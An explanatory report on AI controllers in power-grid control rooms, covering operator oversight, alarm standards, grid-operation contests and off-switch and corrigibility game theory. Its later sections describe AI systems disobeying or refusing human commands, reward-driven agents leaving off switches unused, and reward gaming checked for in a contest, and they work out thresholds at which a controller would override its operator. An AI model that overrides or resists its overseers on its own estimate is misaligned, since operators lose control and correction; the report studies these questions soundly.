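How well results from students apply to operators depends on the question. *Novices as models of expert operators*, which draws on tests at a US nuclear research facility, argues that students can stand in for operators when researchers look for workload-related safety problems. Recognising bad advice is different because it depends on knowing the plant. In a larger experiment on the same formaldehyde simulator, Amazu and others gave their 92 participants, mostly students, a five-minute video and then 30 to 45 minutes of training. Participants could learn the screens in that time, but they could hardly learn the plant well enough to notice an odd recommendation.

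### What grid operators have contributed so far

Research with grid operators has mostly examined what they need and think. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026), senior and regional operators at TenneT explained their reasoning aloud during two control-room sessions. Their decisions depended heavily on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecast was. Operators have time to explore a day ahead, when they don't yet know which congestion will occur, but little time to study the answer close to real time, when the problem is clear.

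The researchers used this to design new ways of working with GridOptions, TenneT's advisory tool. After an unexpected outage, the operator would restrict the AI's search to one region and to options that fit within five minutes, and the AI would return a few results with their trade-offs. For the day ahead, the operator would compare several weather forecasts and have the AI test whether a plan made for one would also work under another. These are designs, and the researchers did not measure errors or workload in the sessions.

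For *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) sent a questionnaire to Nordic grid operators. The respondents saw automation as essential for a grid that needs more active balancing, but worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Some of their hesitation came from past experience with outdated systems and too many tools. Because only 15 people responded, the answers can identify concerns to investigate but not show how common they are. A questionnaire also cannot show whether an operator would notice a wrong recommendation on a night shift.

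### What a confirmation is worth

When a controller contests a command, the operator's answer is useful only if it depends on whether the command was sound. Before the answer, there are some odds that the command is a mistake. After the operator confirms it, those odds become

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{confirm} \mid \text{mistake})}{P(\text{confirm} \mid \text{sound})}$$

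If the operator confirms mistaken commands as readily as sound ones, the fraction is 1 and the confirmation adds nothing.

Suppose a controller contests 100 commands, of which 80 are sound and 20 are mistakes. The invented figures below show how three operators might respond.

| Operator's behaviour | Sound commands confirmed | Mistakes confirmed | Mistakes among confirmed commands |
|---|---|---|---|
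| Checks each objection | 76 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 3% |
| Confirms by habit | 79 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 19% |
| Gives in to the controller | 8 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 20% |

A confirmation from the operator who checks gives the controller good reason to go ahead. The operator who confirms out of habit reduces the share of mistakes only from 20 to 19 per cent. If asked to confirm again, that operator would probably just click again, much as a caller can confirm a wrong breaker number out of habit after hearing it read back.

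Automation bias produces the third pattern. This operator withdraws 72 sound commands because the controller objected, so contesting a command has nearly the same effect as refusing it. The records would look excellent legally, since a person made every decision. But because the operator almost always gives way, a company that counted withdrawn commands as errors caught would wrongly conclude that the controller's objections were almost always right.

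Operators' bias toward accepting automated advice can also make a command that differs from that advice more informative. If the controller has already displayed a recommendation and the operator orders something else, the operator has resisted that bias and may have a reason, such as a phone call about a repair crew. A command that repeats the recommendation is weaker evidence, because the operator may have accepted it without checking. This reasoning fails if the operator never saw the recommendation or clicked on the wrong line.

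A company could estimate the two rates in the formula by having its operators handle contested commands in a simulator, where the trainers know which ones are mistakes. Live records are a poor substitute because it is often unclear afterwards whether a harmless command was sound or just lucky. They can still show whether an operator confirms every contested command within a second, in which case the operator is unlikely to be reading the objections.

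### Remedies

An explanation could help an operator check an objection instead of reacting to it by habit. In the formaldehyde experiment, participants who rated the AI as easier to understand also had higher awareness on one measure. This is only a correlation, and people who understood the plant better may have found the AI clearer. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) describes three simulator experiments with licensed nuclear crews. The first two showed crews what interlocks, controllers and other automatic devices were doing. Seeing what a device is doing helps an operator follow it, but doesn't necessarily reveal that it is working from a wrong measurement.

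Bainbridge set a more demanding standard. If operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods, criteria and a speed that they can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. An objection based on an N-1 check comes close to meeting this standard, but one based on a learned estimate of future reward doesn't, even if the text accompanying it is fluent.

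Another approach is to ask the operator for a plan before showing the controller's. The operator then still chooses actions, the step that seems to matter most in the laboratory experiments, and the controller gets a judgement that its own advice hasn't influenced. Koster and colleagues' designs do this in part, since the operator sets limits on the search before the AI proposes anything.

Asking operators for their own plan first gives them extra work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer. This approach therefore suits day-ahead work better than the minutes after a line trips.

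To preserve manual skill, Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where manual control would be absurd. In a grid control room, operators might solve the first congestion problem of the day without the controller's recommendation. The controller could still run its safety check in the background, so that practice didn't expose customers to an obvious mistake. Bainbridge did not test the proposal, and a trial would need to run for months because manual skills fade slowly.

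Operators can use simulators to practise for dangerous events that rarely happen on shift. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies, using events that the trainer knows about and the trainee doesn't. Some drills with a learned controller should include wrong advice and unjustified objections from it. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis trained participants on failures of the automation, so operators who had practised for such failures might do better than those results suggest.

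Planted errors also belong in the simulator. Raising the rate of false advice in live operation would keep operators alert, but Bainbridge warned that they would stop trusting the system. Drills avoid that problem but take staff time, and they take more as the controller improves, because operators who step in once a year rather than every day have to get nearly all their practice from training.

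## How can a controller call for attention without overloading operators?

An operator who steps in only once a year relies on the controller to call at the right moment and not too often before then. Refineries and chemical plants have had the same problem with ordinary alarms for decades. Their engineers have used that experience to write standards that a grid company could apply to a controller's warnings and objections.

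### What counts as an alarm

Three documents guide most alarm design in the process industries. EEMUA 191 is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body. ISA-18.2 is an American standard that the International Society of Automation published in 2009 and updated in 2016. IEC 62682 is the international counterpart, now in its second edition.

IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects definitions and targets from earlier editions of these documents. An alarm is a signal, usually a sound and a flashing message, that indicates a problem requiring the operator to act. A message that a standby pump has started as expected isn't an alarm, because the operator doesn't need to act on it. The current edition of EEMUA's guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024), has separate categories for such messages, called alerts,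 events and prompts.

The operator also needs time to act. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and come early enough for the operator to complete it before conditions get worse. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) divides the operator's task into detecting, diagnosing and responding. Suppose an operator needs two minutes to notice that a tank is filling, three to find out why and five to close the right valve. Even an accurate alarm would come two minutes too late if it sounded eight minutes before the tank overflowed.

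The IChemE Safety Centre lists these targets for a single operator's console:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for a long time, such as 24 hours | Fewer than 5 | More than 20 |

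The first target assumes that an operator takes about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant recover. An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. In practice, it starts when there are more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when there are fewer than five in ten minutes. About 80 per cent of alarms should have low priority, 15 per cent medium and 5 per cent high, because a high priority does little to help operators choose what to deal with first if half the alarms have it.

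Much of the work of meeting these targets is removing alarms. A few faulty alarms often cause a large part of the load, such as a level alarm that switches on and off as the liquid ripples around the limit. Engineers can stop this by setting the alarm to clear only when the level has dropped well below the limit. They can also automatically suppress meaningless alarms, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that is switched off. Operators can "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a limited time. The time limit matters because people forget to turn things back on, as the MISO analyst did in 2003 after turning off the automatic analysis.

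Good alarm design can greatly reduce the number of alarms operators face. Honeywell's *Synopsis* of a 1997 engineering colloquium reports that the Sizewell nuclear plant in England would have averaged around 6,500 alarms a day, or 45 every ten minutes, without measures such as shelving and showing one alarm for a whole group. Engineers applied the principle of "one cause, one alarm" to four parallel sets of reactor protection equipment and cut their alarms from 696 to 233. Some of the resistance came from operators, who were used to a busy alarm list.

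A grid company can't simply copy the numbers, because the IChemE Safety Centre based them on large process plants with a central control room and advises other industries to adjust them. A storm can trip several lines within a minute, and each trip can set off a string of alarms from breakers, relays and voltage meters. A grid control room may therefore need to group alarms more than a refinery does to stay under the same limit.

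### Five hours of alarms at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A lightning storm had upset the plant that morning, and staff spent about five hours trying to steady it. During that time, the control system showed a control valve as open when it was shut. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel with no way out until it overfilled the equipment downstream and escaped.

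The operators faced a barrage of alarms throughout those five hours. HSE's investigation found that in the last 11 minutes the two operators had to deal with 275 alarms. At one every 2.4 seconds, 25 times the threshold for an alarm flood, just acknowledging each alarm would have left no time to think about any of them.

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* says that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also lists poor maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The control panel's graphics gave no overview of the process. An overview would have helped because the decisive clue was that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it, which no single alarm could show.

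A learned controller with access to the flow measurements might have detected the imbalance hours before the explosion. But if it had reported the imbalance as another line in the alarm list, the operators would probably have missed it. The IChemE Safety Centre notes that operators in an alarm flood are likely to abandon the alarms and look for the cause by other means. An important warning therefore needs its own place on the screen, which the company has to keep free of everything else.

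Much lower alarm rates also do harm. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a human factors briefing note, describes an Australian gas plant that exploded in 1998, where operators routinely ignored alarms. The alarms came 300 to 400 times a day, an average of only two or three every ten minutes. The operators had time to look at each one, but they had learned from experience that most didn't matter.

Alarm overload persists in some places despite three decades of guidance. In research from 2025, Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships, examined about 40 million alarm-related events from 11 ships over some 48,000 hours of operation. It found too many alarms during upsets and an overwhelming number of nuisance alarms with little operational value.

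### Treating an objection as an alarm

When a controller objects to a command, its objection meets the definition of an alarm because the operator must confirm or change the command within a limited time. The company should therefore count objections towards its alarm rate. If a message only reports that a different substation split would leave a line at 80 per cent of its limit instead of 85, the operator does not need to act, so the message belongs on a display to consult when there is time.

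The requirement for a defined response also affects how an alert is worded. "High risk: confirm?" identifies neither the risk nor a way to reduce it. In the earlier three-line example, the controller could instead name the overload that a second failure would cause and the cut in transfer that would prevent it.

An objection to a command needs less of the operator's attention than an ordinary alarm in one respect, because it appears when the operator is already looking at the equipment concerned. But operators tend to give more commands when something has gone wrong, so objections will be most frequent when the alarm list is already full.

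Suppose a line trips and the grid is no longer N-1 secure. Over the next ten minutes, the operator gives six commands to fix this. After each of the first five, losing one more element would still cause an overload. A controller that applies the N-1 check to each command would therefore object five times about a problem the operator is already fixing. Under the Sizewell principle, the controller would report the insecure state once and then object only to a command that made it worse.

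Shelving could help with risks that an operator has accepted. An operator who knowingly gives up the N-1 margin for a 20-minute switching job could shelve the controller's objection for that long. The objection should return early if the situation changes, for example if the calculated overload grows or a thunderstorm approaches, because the operator accepted only the original risk.

### A budget for the operator's attention

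Alarm standards limit the number of alarms but don't specify when a controller should interrupt an operator. RTE and its partners had agents make that choice in their 2021 grid contest, which attracted 100 participants. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and results. Each agent ran a simulated grid for 24 separate weeks while an automatic opponent disconnected a line about once a day. The agent could raise an alarm to warn that it might be about to fail, and had to name one of three areas as the source of the trouble.

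Alarms drew on an attention budget, a modelled limit on how often the agent could call on the operator. Each alarm used 1 unit, and the budget recovered at 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of 3. An agent with a full budget could raise three alarms in quick succession, but would then have to wait about 16 hours for the next. The sustained rate of 1.5 alarms a day is roughly a hundredth of what the process standards accept for a whole console, which makes sense when each alarm requires the operator to stop other work and study the grid.

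The ideal alarm came 35 minutes before a blackout. An alarm less than 10 minutes ahead didn't count, because an operator would have no time to study the problem, and neither did one more than an hour ahead, because it was too unspecific. For an alarm *d* minutes before the failure, the score was

$$S = 100\left[1 - \left(\frac{35 - d}{25}\right)^2\right] \times F$$

where *F* is 1 if the agent named the right area and about 0.67 if it didn't. (The published formula lacks the square, but the published scores fit only with it.) An alarm 20 minutes ahead that named the wrong area scored about 43. An agent that got through the week without a blackout scored 100, and one that failed without a valid alarm scored −200. The alarm score made up 30 per cent of the total, and the cost of operating the grid made up the rest.

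Marot and colleagues looked closely at the two best agents, which their teams had entered as xd_silly and SupremaciaChina.

| | xd_silly (winner) | SupremaciaChina |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks survived | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Failures with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Valid alarms that named the right area | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Share of time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |

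The row on areas follows from the scores of the individual alarms. Picking one of the three areas at random would be right a third of the time, so one correct area in nine alarms is no better than guessing. An operator who trusted these alarms would usually have looked first in the wrong part of the grid.

The winner used a neural network to search for sequences of up to four actions and simulated the best ones. It raised an alarm only if no sequence would clear the overload. SupremaciaChina reacted more directly to overloads and disconnected lines, with some help from a model that had learned when an alarm was appropriate, so it used up its budget faster. In one January week it raised its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout, which was too early to count. It then lacked the budget to raise another alarm and made a long series of switching actions that took the grid far from its normal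 layout, whereas the winner kept the grid running that evening with four actions.

Most of the alarms that came too late followed the sudden loss of a high-voltage line, after which the grid collapsed within minutes. Good timing was also partly luck. In two of the failures, both agents raised their last alarm at nearly the ideal time, but Marot and colleagues think the agents would have raised another, later one if the limit on alarms had allowed it.

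A further experiment suggests that simple alarm rules will work less well as controllers improve, because a capable agent solves the easy problems and leaves the failures that such rules can't recognise. Marot and colleagues tested two agents with a rule that raised an alarm if one line was out of service and another was overloaded. With an agent that never acted, the rule gave a valid alarm in 14 of 24 scenarios. With an agent that searched for remedies, it did so in only 10, because it kept raising alarms about overloads that the agent then fixed. Adding a simulation of possible line losses raised the figures to 21 and 13.

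The contest had no human participants. Its simulated operator had the same amount of attention to spare on a quiet night as in a storm, and lost the same amount to a useful alarm as to a useless one. Nor did an alarm bring any help, since the agent carried on alone and the blackout happened regardless. The results therefore show how well agents can ration their calls under a fixed rule. Whether 35 minutes is enough for a real operator to take over, or 1.5 calls a day is too many, remains to be tested. (Marot and colleagues checked whether any agent had blacked out its grid on purpose to collect the points for a well-timed alarm, and found no sign of it.)

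### Warnings about what the agent can't handle

Predicting a blackout 35 minutes ahead partly requires predicting which line the opponent will disconnect, which nobody can do reliably. The 2023 contest avoided this problem by making the warning conditional. Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by the company whose agent won, explains that agents had to raise an alert when they might be unable to handle a contingency in the next hour. In effect, an alert means that the grid is fine now but the agent may not cope if a line fails.

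Artelys' agent won the contest because of its alerts. It scored slightly lower than the runner-up on operating cost and clearly lower on use of renewable energy, but earned 61 points for alerts against the runner-up's 49. The combined score doesn't show how many needless alerts an operator would have had to read, and again no operator took part. Artelys says that designing the interface between agent and operator is probably the most crucial remaining challenge.

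A conditional alert suits a control room because it has the same form as an N-1 result. Unlike a bare statement that the agent has low confidence, it gives the operator something to check. The operator can simulate the loss of the line named in the alert, see whether the agent's planned response works, and prepare a better one if it doesn't.

Another approach is to have a second program monitor the agent. In *Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) collected about 40,000 simulated failures from three agents, one of which never acted. They then trained several models to predict from the state of the grid whether it would fail in 5, 15 or 25 minutes or survive. The best model, which combined many small decision trees, distinguished failure from survival with 87 per cent accuracy, including on a separate set of scenarios.

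The 87 per cent figure combines all three warning times, and failure is hardest to predict at the earliest. When failure was 25 minutes away, the model wrongly predicted survival in 38 per cent of cases. Its predictions were much more certain at 5 minutes, but by then an operator can do little. More than half of its 30 most informative inputs measured how long a particular line had been overloaded, which an operator can already see on an ordinary display.

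Half of the test cases were failures, whereas a real grid almost never fails. In cases where the grid survived, the model's average predicted probability of survival was 90 per cent. If that means one false warning in every ten checks, checking every five minutes over eight busy hours would produce about ten false warnings. A full budget in the 2021 contest would have allowed only three warnings.

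One finding from the same data supports conditional alerts. In 4,057 of the failures, about a tenth of the total, the simulated opponent had disconnected one particular line. The remaining lines in that area then overloaded, and the grid collapsed in less than 15 minutes, whatever the agent did. No forecast could have given 25 minutes' notice of a random disconnection, but a program could have worked out long beforehand that losing this line would collapse the grid. But that alert would always be on, and operators would soon stop noticing it. The alert list should therefore contain only dangers that come and go, and permanent weaknesses should be reported to the planners who can reinforce the grid.

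The European AI4REALNET project, which helped fund the study by Lehna and colleagues, has continued work on such warnings. Its software includes a module that predicts an agent's failures. A useful next test would be to show operators the module's warnings alongside their normal alarms during a simulated shift.

### Language models that explain alarms

Making existing alarms quicker to understand also saves attention. In March 2026, EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) presented aLLarMa, an application that lets operators ask questions about alarms and grid data in plain English. It can list the voltage alarms at a substation, find alarms that keep switching on and off, or count alarms by hour. It returns a table, a diagram and a language model's explanation, which is shorter for experts than for trainees. A recent version also suggests basic actions.

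The research institute keeps the operational data separate from the language model and says its guardrails "eliminate hallucinations". That is a strong claim for an early-stage tool, and the presentation gives no results from trials with operators. Keeping the data separate can ensure that the table is correct, but the explanation beside it could still name the wrong cause.

The safest use is probably in quiet periods, when an engineer can ask which alarms caused most of last month's load and then remove them. In an alarm flood like the one at Milford Haven, operators have no time to type questions. A tool that grouped 275 alarms under one suspected cause without being asked would be far more valuable, but also more dangerous if it named the wrong cause, because operators would have little chance to check it. Operators should be able to open the individual alarms behind the summary easily,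 and the summary should never hide an established safety alarm.

Explaining a controller's objection carries a similar risk. If the N-1 calculation shows 900 MW on a 500 MW line, a language model can describe the overload clearly, but it shouldn't decide whether to object. The security agencies' 2025 guidance would keep that kind of safety decision away from language models.

### Why most objections could be wrong

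Even an accurate checker will mostly raise false objections if dangerous commands are rare. Suppose operators give 100,000 commands, of which 100 are dangerous. A checker catches 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly objects to 1 per cent of the safe ones. It therefore raises 95 correct objections and 999 false ones, and the probability that a given objection is correct is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 0.09$$

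So about 9 per cent of its objections are right, although the checker is right about 99 per cent of all commands.

The checker adds little to operators' workload. If a control room handles 100,000 commands a year, the checker flags three a day. If each takes a minute to review, operators work about 11 minutes for every flagged command that is actually dangerous, which is worthwhile if the alternative is a blackout.

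The damage comes as operators learn, over a few months, that about ten objections in eleven are mistaken. Confirming without reading then becomes the sensible habit, as at the Australian gas plant. If operators confirm nine dangerous commands out of ten, the checker's 95 correct objections prevent only nine or ten mistakes. Automation bias could instead lead operators to withdraw hundreds of sound commands because the machine objected.

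Catching more of the dangerous commands hardly improves the odds, but reducing false objections does:

| Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands wrongly contested | Correct objections | False objections | Share of objections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 80 | 100 | 44% |

The checker in the last row misses 20 dangerous commands, compared with 5 for the one in the first row. It could still prevent more accidents if operators read its objections, which are right nearly half the time, but ignore those of the first checker, which are right a tenth of the time. Engineers who tune a checker only to miss as few dangerous commands as possible may therefore make the control room less safe.

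Whether an objection counts as a false alarm depends on the operator as well as the calculation. If an operator knowingly gives up the N-1 margin to clear an overload, the checker's objection may be a nuisance even if its figures are correct. A more accurate power flow model won't prevent such objections, but telling the checker what the operator already knows and has accepted could.

A company should also limit how much protection it claims from such a checker. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, which covers hazardous sites such as chemical plants, treats an alarm and the operator's response to it as a single safety function. A company that claims this function reduces a risk by a factor of more than 10 has to meet the stricter standard for safety instrumented systems. Suppose operators withdraw 90 per cent of the dangerous commands that the checker in the example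 contests. Together, the checker and the operators stop 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86 per cent, of dangerous commands, which reduces the number that go through by a factor of about 7. A perfect checker would raise this factor only to 10, because operators would still confirm one dangerous command in ten.

A company can raise the share of correct objections by letting the checker interrupt only where danger is more common, for example when someone opens a line on a heavily loaded part of the grid. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 commands fall in this group and include 90 of the 100 dangerous ones. With the same error rates, the checker raises about 86 correct objections and 49 false ones, so nearly two thirds are right. The false objection rate may be higher on a stressed grid, where more results lie close to a limit. The ten dangerous commands outside the group also go through without an objection.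 The controller can still check the other 95,000 commands in the background and log the results, so engineers can find out whether those commands were as safe as they assumed.

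## When is it better to defer to a fallible operator?

A controller that interrupts only for riskier commands still needs a rule for how sure it must be before interrupting. Both operators and controllers make mistakes, and objecting to a correct command wastes time. For about a decade, AI safety researchers have studied a simpler version of this problem using small mathematical games between one machine and one person.

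### A machine with an off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known of these games. A robot is considering an action but is unsure of its value to a person, *U*, which may be negative. The robot can act at once, which yields *U*; switch itself off, which yields 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch. The robot aims to get the best result for the person.

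If the person always allows good actions and stops harmful ones, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. Its advantage over the better of the other two choices is

$$\Delta = \min\big(E[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; E[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\big)$$

The first term is the value of the good actions the robot would lose by switching itself off. The second is the harm it would do by acting without asking. If the robot is certain the action is good, the second term is zero and the robot gains nothing by asking.

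*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's estimate of the booking's value to her is spread evenly between −40 and 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice agrees 60 per cent of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the estimate runs from −10 to 90 instead, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

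That small gain disappears if Rob sometimes mishears Alice's yes as no, or her no as yes. With the first estimate, asking is better until Rob mishears 31 per cent of her answers, but with the more confident estimate, it is better only until he mishears 1.2 per cent. When a machine is fairly confident, even slight doubt about a person's answers can therefore make ignoring them the better choice by the machine's own calculation.

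Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a person who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting becomes

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{correction})$$

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*, and its slope π′ measures how strongly the decision depends on that value. A correction is any decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The robot does better to wait for the person's decision when it is unsure of *U* and the person is much more likely to allow good actions than bad ones. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if the switch were pressed at random. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Grid operators are experts, but an operator who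 confirms every action out of habit has a slope close to zero, as the toddler does.

Designers can't solve this by exaggerating the machine's uncertainty. Doing so makes the machine more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from, as a grid controller does, with its enormous number of possible actions.

### Orders instead of proposals

In the off-switch game, the machine proposes an action and the person decides whether to allow it. A grid operator instead gives a command, and the controller has to respond. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this arrangement. At each step, a person orders an action, and the robot either obeys or does something else. The person knows what they want but sometimes orders the wrong thing. The robot estimates the person's preferences from all the orders so far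 and picks the action that best fits that estimate.

If its model is correct, the best robot of this kind does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. It obeys every order only if the person never errs. Always obeying a fallible person therefore gives worse results on average, and the gap is eventually larger with a person who errs more often, although the best robot takes longer to learn from that person's orders.

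The result changes when the model is wrong. In the simulations, the value of an action depended on ten features. A robot whose model lacked some of them disobeyed more often than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features made the robot more obedient and did no lasting harm. A grid controller whose model has no variable for repair crews would treat an order to keep a healthy line out of service as a mistake.

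Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period to detect whether the robot's model of human preferences is missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless. For each order, it infers preferences from that order alone and checks whether they would have led it to choose the same action. With the right estimation method, its choices should nearly always match the orders. If they don't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

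A grid company could run a longer version by comparing the controller's assessments with operators' commands for several months before letting it object. Frequent disagreement would suggest a gap in the model at least as much as poor operators. The trial would reveal a missing variable that matters every week, but probably not one that matters once in five years. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but err towards obedience while their models are unreliable.

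### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In these games the person has all the information that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and only she knows which. An AI assistant has code that works on just one of the two, and only the assistant has checked which. All four combinations of operating system and code are equally likely.

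| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the person does best by agreeing only when she has the new system, and the average payoff is 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. Old code can at worst waste some time, and when the assistant does ask, she knows the code is new.

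Garber and colleagues prove that if one side has all the other's relevant information, that side can make every decision with no loss. In a control room, neither side does, since the operator has the phone calls and the controller has the simulated contingencies. But if the controller could pass on everything it has, the operator could decide every case with no loss. This is a good reason for the controller to give evidence when it objects, because by naming the line and the overload it passes on most of the relevant information.

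Partial improvements in what the person can see have less predictable effects. In a variant with three operating systems, letting the person see her full version number raised the average payoff from 1 to 1.33, but the best assistant then asked about only one kind of code instead of both. A company therefore can't assume that better displays will make a reward-maximising controller defer to operators more.

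The operator also has to treat an objection as evidence. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors detect a failing shelf bracket that the human operator can't see. The operator puts the chance of a hazard at 30 per cent. A hazardous retrieval would lose 840 and a safe one would gain 430, so she expects a net gain of 49 and would let the robot continue. If asking her doesn't change her mind, it only reduces the payoff by 100. The robot therefore doesn't ask, and the stack probably falls.

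If the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator stops it when it asks. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance that she would want to stop a hazardous retrieval is above 100/840, or about 12 per cent. Tong suggests keeping such requests rare so that they remain informative.

### Assumptions that fail in a control room

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines three assumptions behind the original off-switch result: the game lasts one round, the person is rational, and giving feedback takes no time or effort. None of these holds in a control room, where operators give many commands in a shift, sometimes make mistakes, and need time and attention to answer each question.

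*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models repeated decisions and includes a penalty for using the human's attention. At each step, the machine chooses to act or ask, while the person chooses to trust or oversee. In one simulation, the machine had to cross a map with patches of lava. The simulated human didn't know the destination and could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. After training, the machine asked near the lava, acted alone elsewhere, and reached its goal without touching the lava. This is encouraging for operators who can recognise danger but can't match the controller's planning. However, the person can't intervene unless the machine asks, which would be unacceptable on a power grid. The work also involved no human participants, and in a second experiment language models played both roles.

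Switching off is also a poor model of rejecting a grid command. The original game gives switching off a fixed value of zero, but a grid left alone may be heading for an overload, so the harm from doing nothing can grow by the minute. Garber and colleagues' version lets the value of switching off vary with the situation, but it still has only one round.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed their game for a machine that is unsure what a person wants. Operators and controllers mostly have the same goals but disagree about the facts. The same algebra applies to factual disagreements, as long as the operator's decision reflects facts the controller lacks.

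An ordinary reinforcement learning agent is certain of its fixed reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that such an agent has reason to leave its off switch working only if the person never errs. Engineers could make the agent uncertain about its reward, but *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) points out that the first version of an advanced system may contain errors, and people still need to be able to redirect it. According to *New paper*, a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Carey favours systems that obey a shutdown command as long as one small, verified module works correctly. In a control room, that would mean a disconnect switch that doesn't depend on the controller's own estimates.

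### A threshold for objecting

A simple rule can show how these considerations trade off. The rule and all its numbers are invented for illustration and don't come from any of the papers above. Let *p* be the chance that a command is mistaken, *H* the loss if a mistaken command runs, *D* the loss from delaying a correct one, and *q* the chance that a query leads the operator to correct a mistake. Assume that delaying a mistaken command causes no loss.

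A controller that yields has an expected loss of *pH*. One that contests, and then accepts the operator's answer, has an expected loss of *p*(1 − *q*)*H* + (1 − *p*)*D*. Contesting is therefore better when

$$p\,q\,H > (1-p)\,D, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{D}{D + qH}$$

With *H* set at 1,000, the threshold varies widely:

| Situation | *D* | *q* | Contest if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
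| A maintenance order that can wait a minute | 20 | 0.8 | 2.4% |
| The last remedy before a line trips | 400 | 0.8 | 33% |
| A maintenance order, with an operator who usually confirms by habit | 20 | 0.2 | 9% |

A controller that uses one confidence threshold for all commands would object far too often in an emergency or far too rarely during routine operation.

In the earlier example, about 8.7 per cent of the checker's objections were correct. For a maintenance order, that is well above the threshold of 2.4 per cent, so objecting is worthwhile. If false alarms then lead operators to confirm by habit and *q* falls to 0.2, the threshold rises to 9.1 per cent and the same objections are no longer worth making. The rule understates the harm of a false objection because it treats each command separately and so leaves out the way false objections make later ones less effective.

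It also leaves out operators who withdraw correct commands because the controller objected. Suppose each withdrawal of a correct command causes a loss of 1,000, and the operator withdraws one in 20 when the controller objects. The average loss from contesting a correct command is then 20 + 1,000/20 = 70, and the threshold for a maintenance order rises from 2.4 to 8 per cent. If the operator withdraws nine in ten, the threshold is above 50 per cent.

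A controller can also refuse a command regardless of the operator's answer. If refusing a correct command costs 1,000, the expected loss is 1,000(1 − *p*). With *D* at 20 and *q* at 0.8, this is lower than the loss from contesting only when *p* is above about 83 per cent. The threshold is this high because the operator's confirmation is evidence that the command is correct. If the odds are about five to one that a command is mistaken, they fall to roughly even once the operator confirms it, because the operator confirms only a fifth of mistaken commands. The threshold is higher still for an operator who is better at catching mistakes.

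The threshold for refusing is much lower when carrying out a wrong command could do far more harm than refusing a correct one. Suppose a command might re-energise a line with a repair crew on it, and *H* is 100,000 while the loss from refusing a correct command is still 1,000. Refusing is then better once *p* exceeds about 5 per cent.

### The weak point is the controller's own estimate

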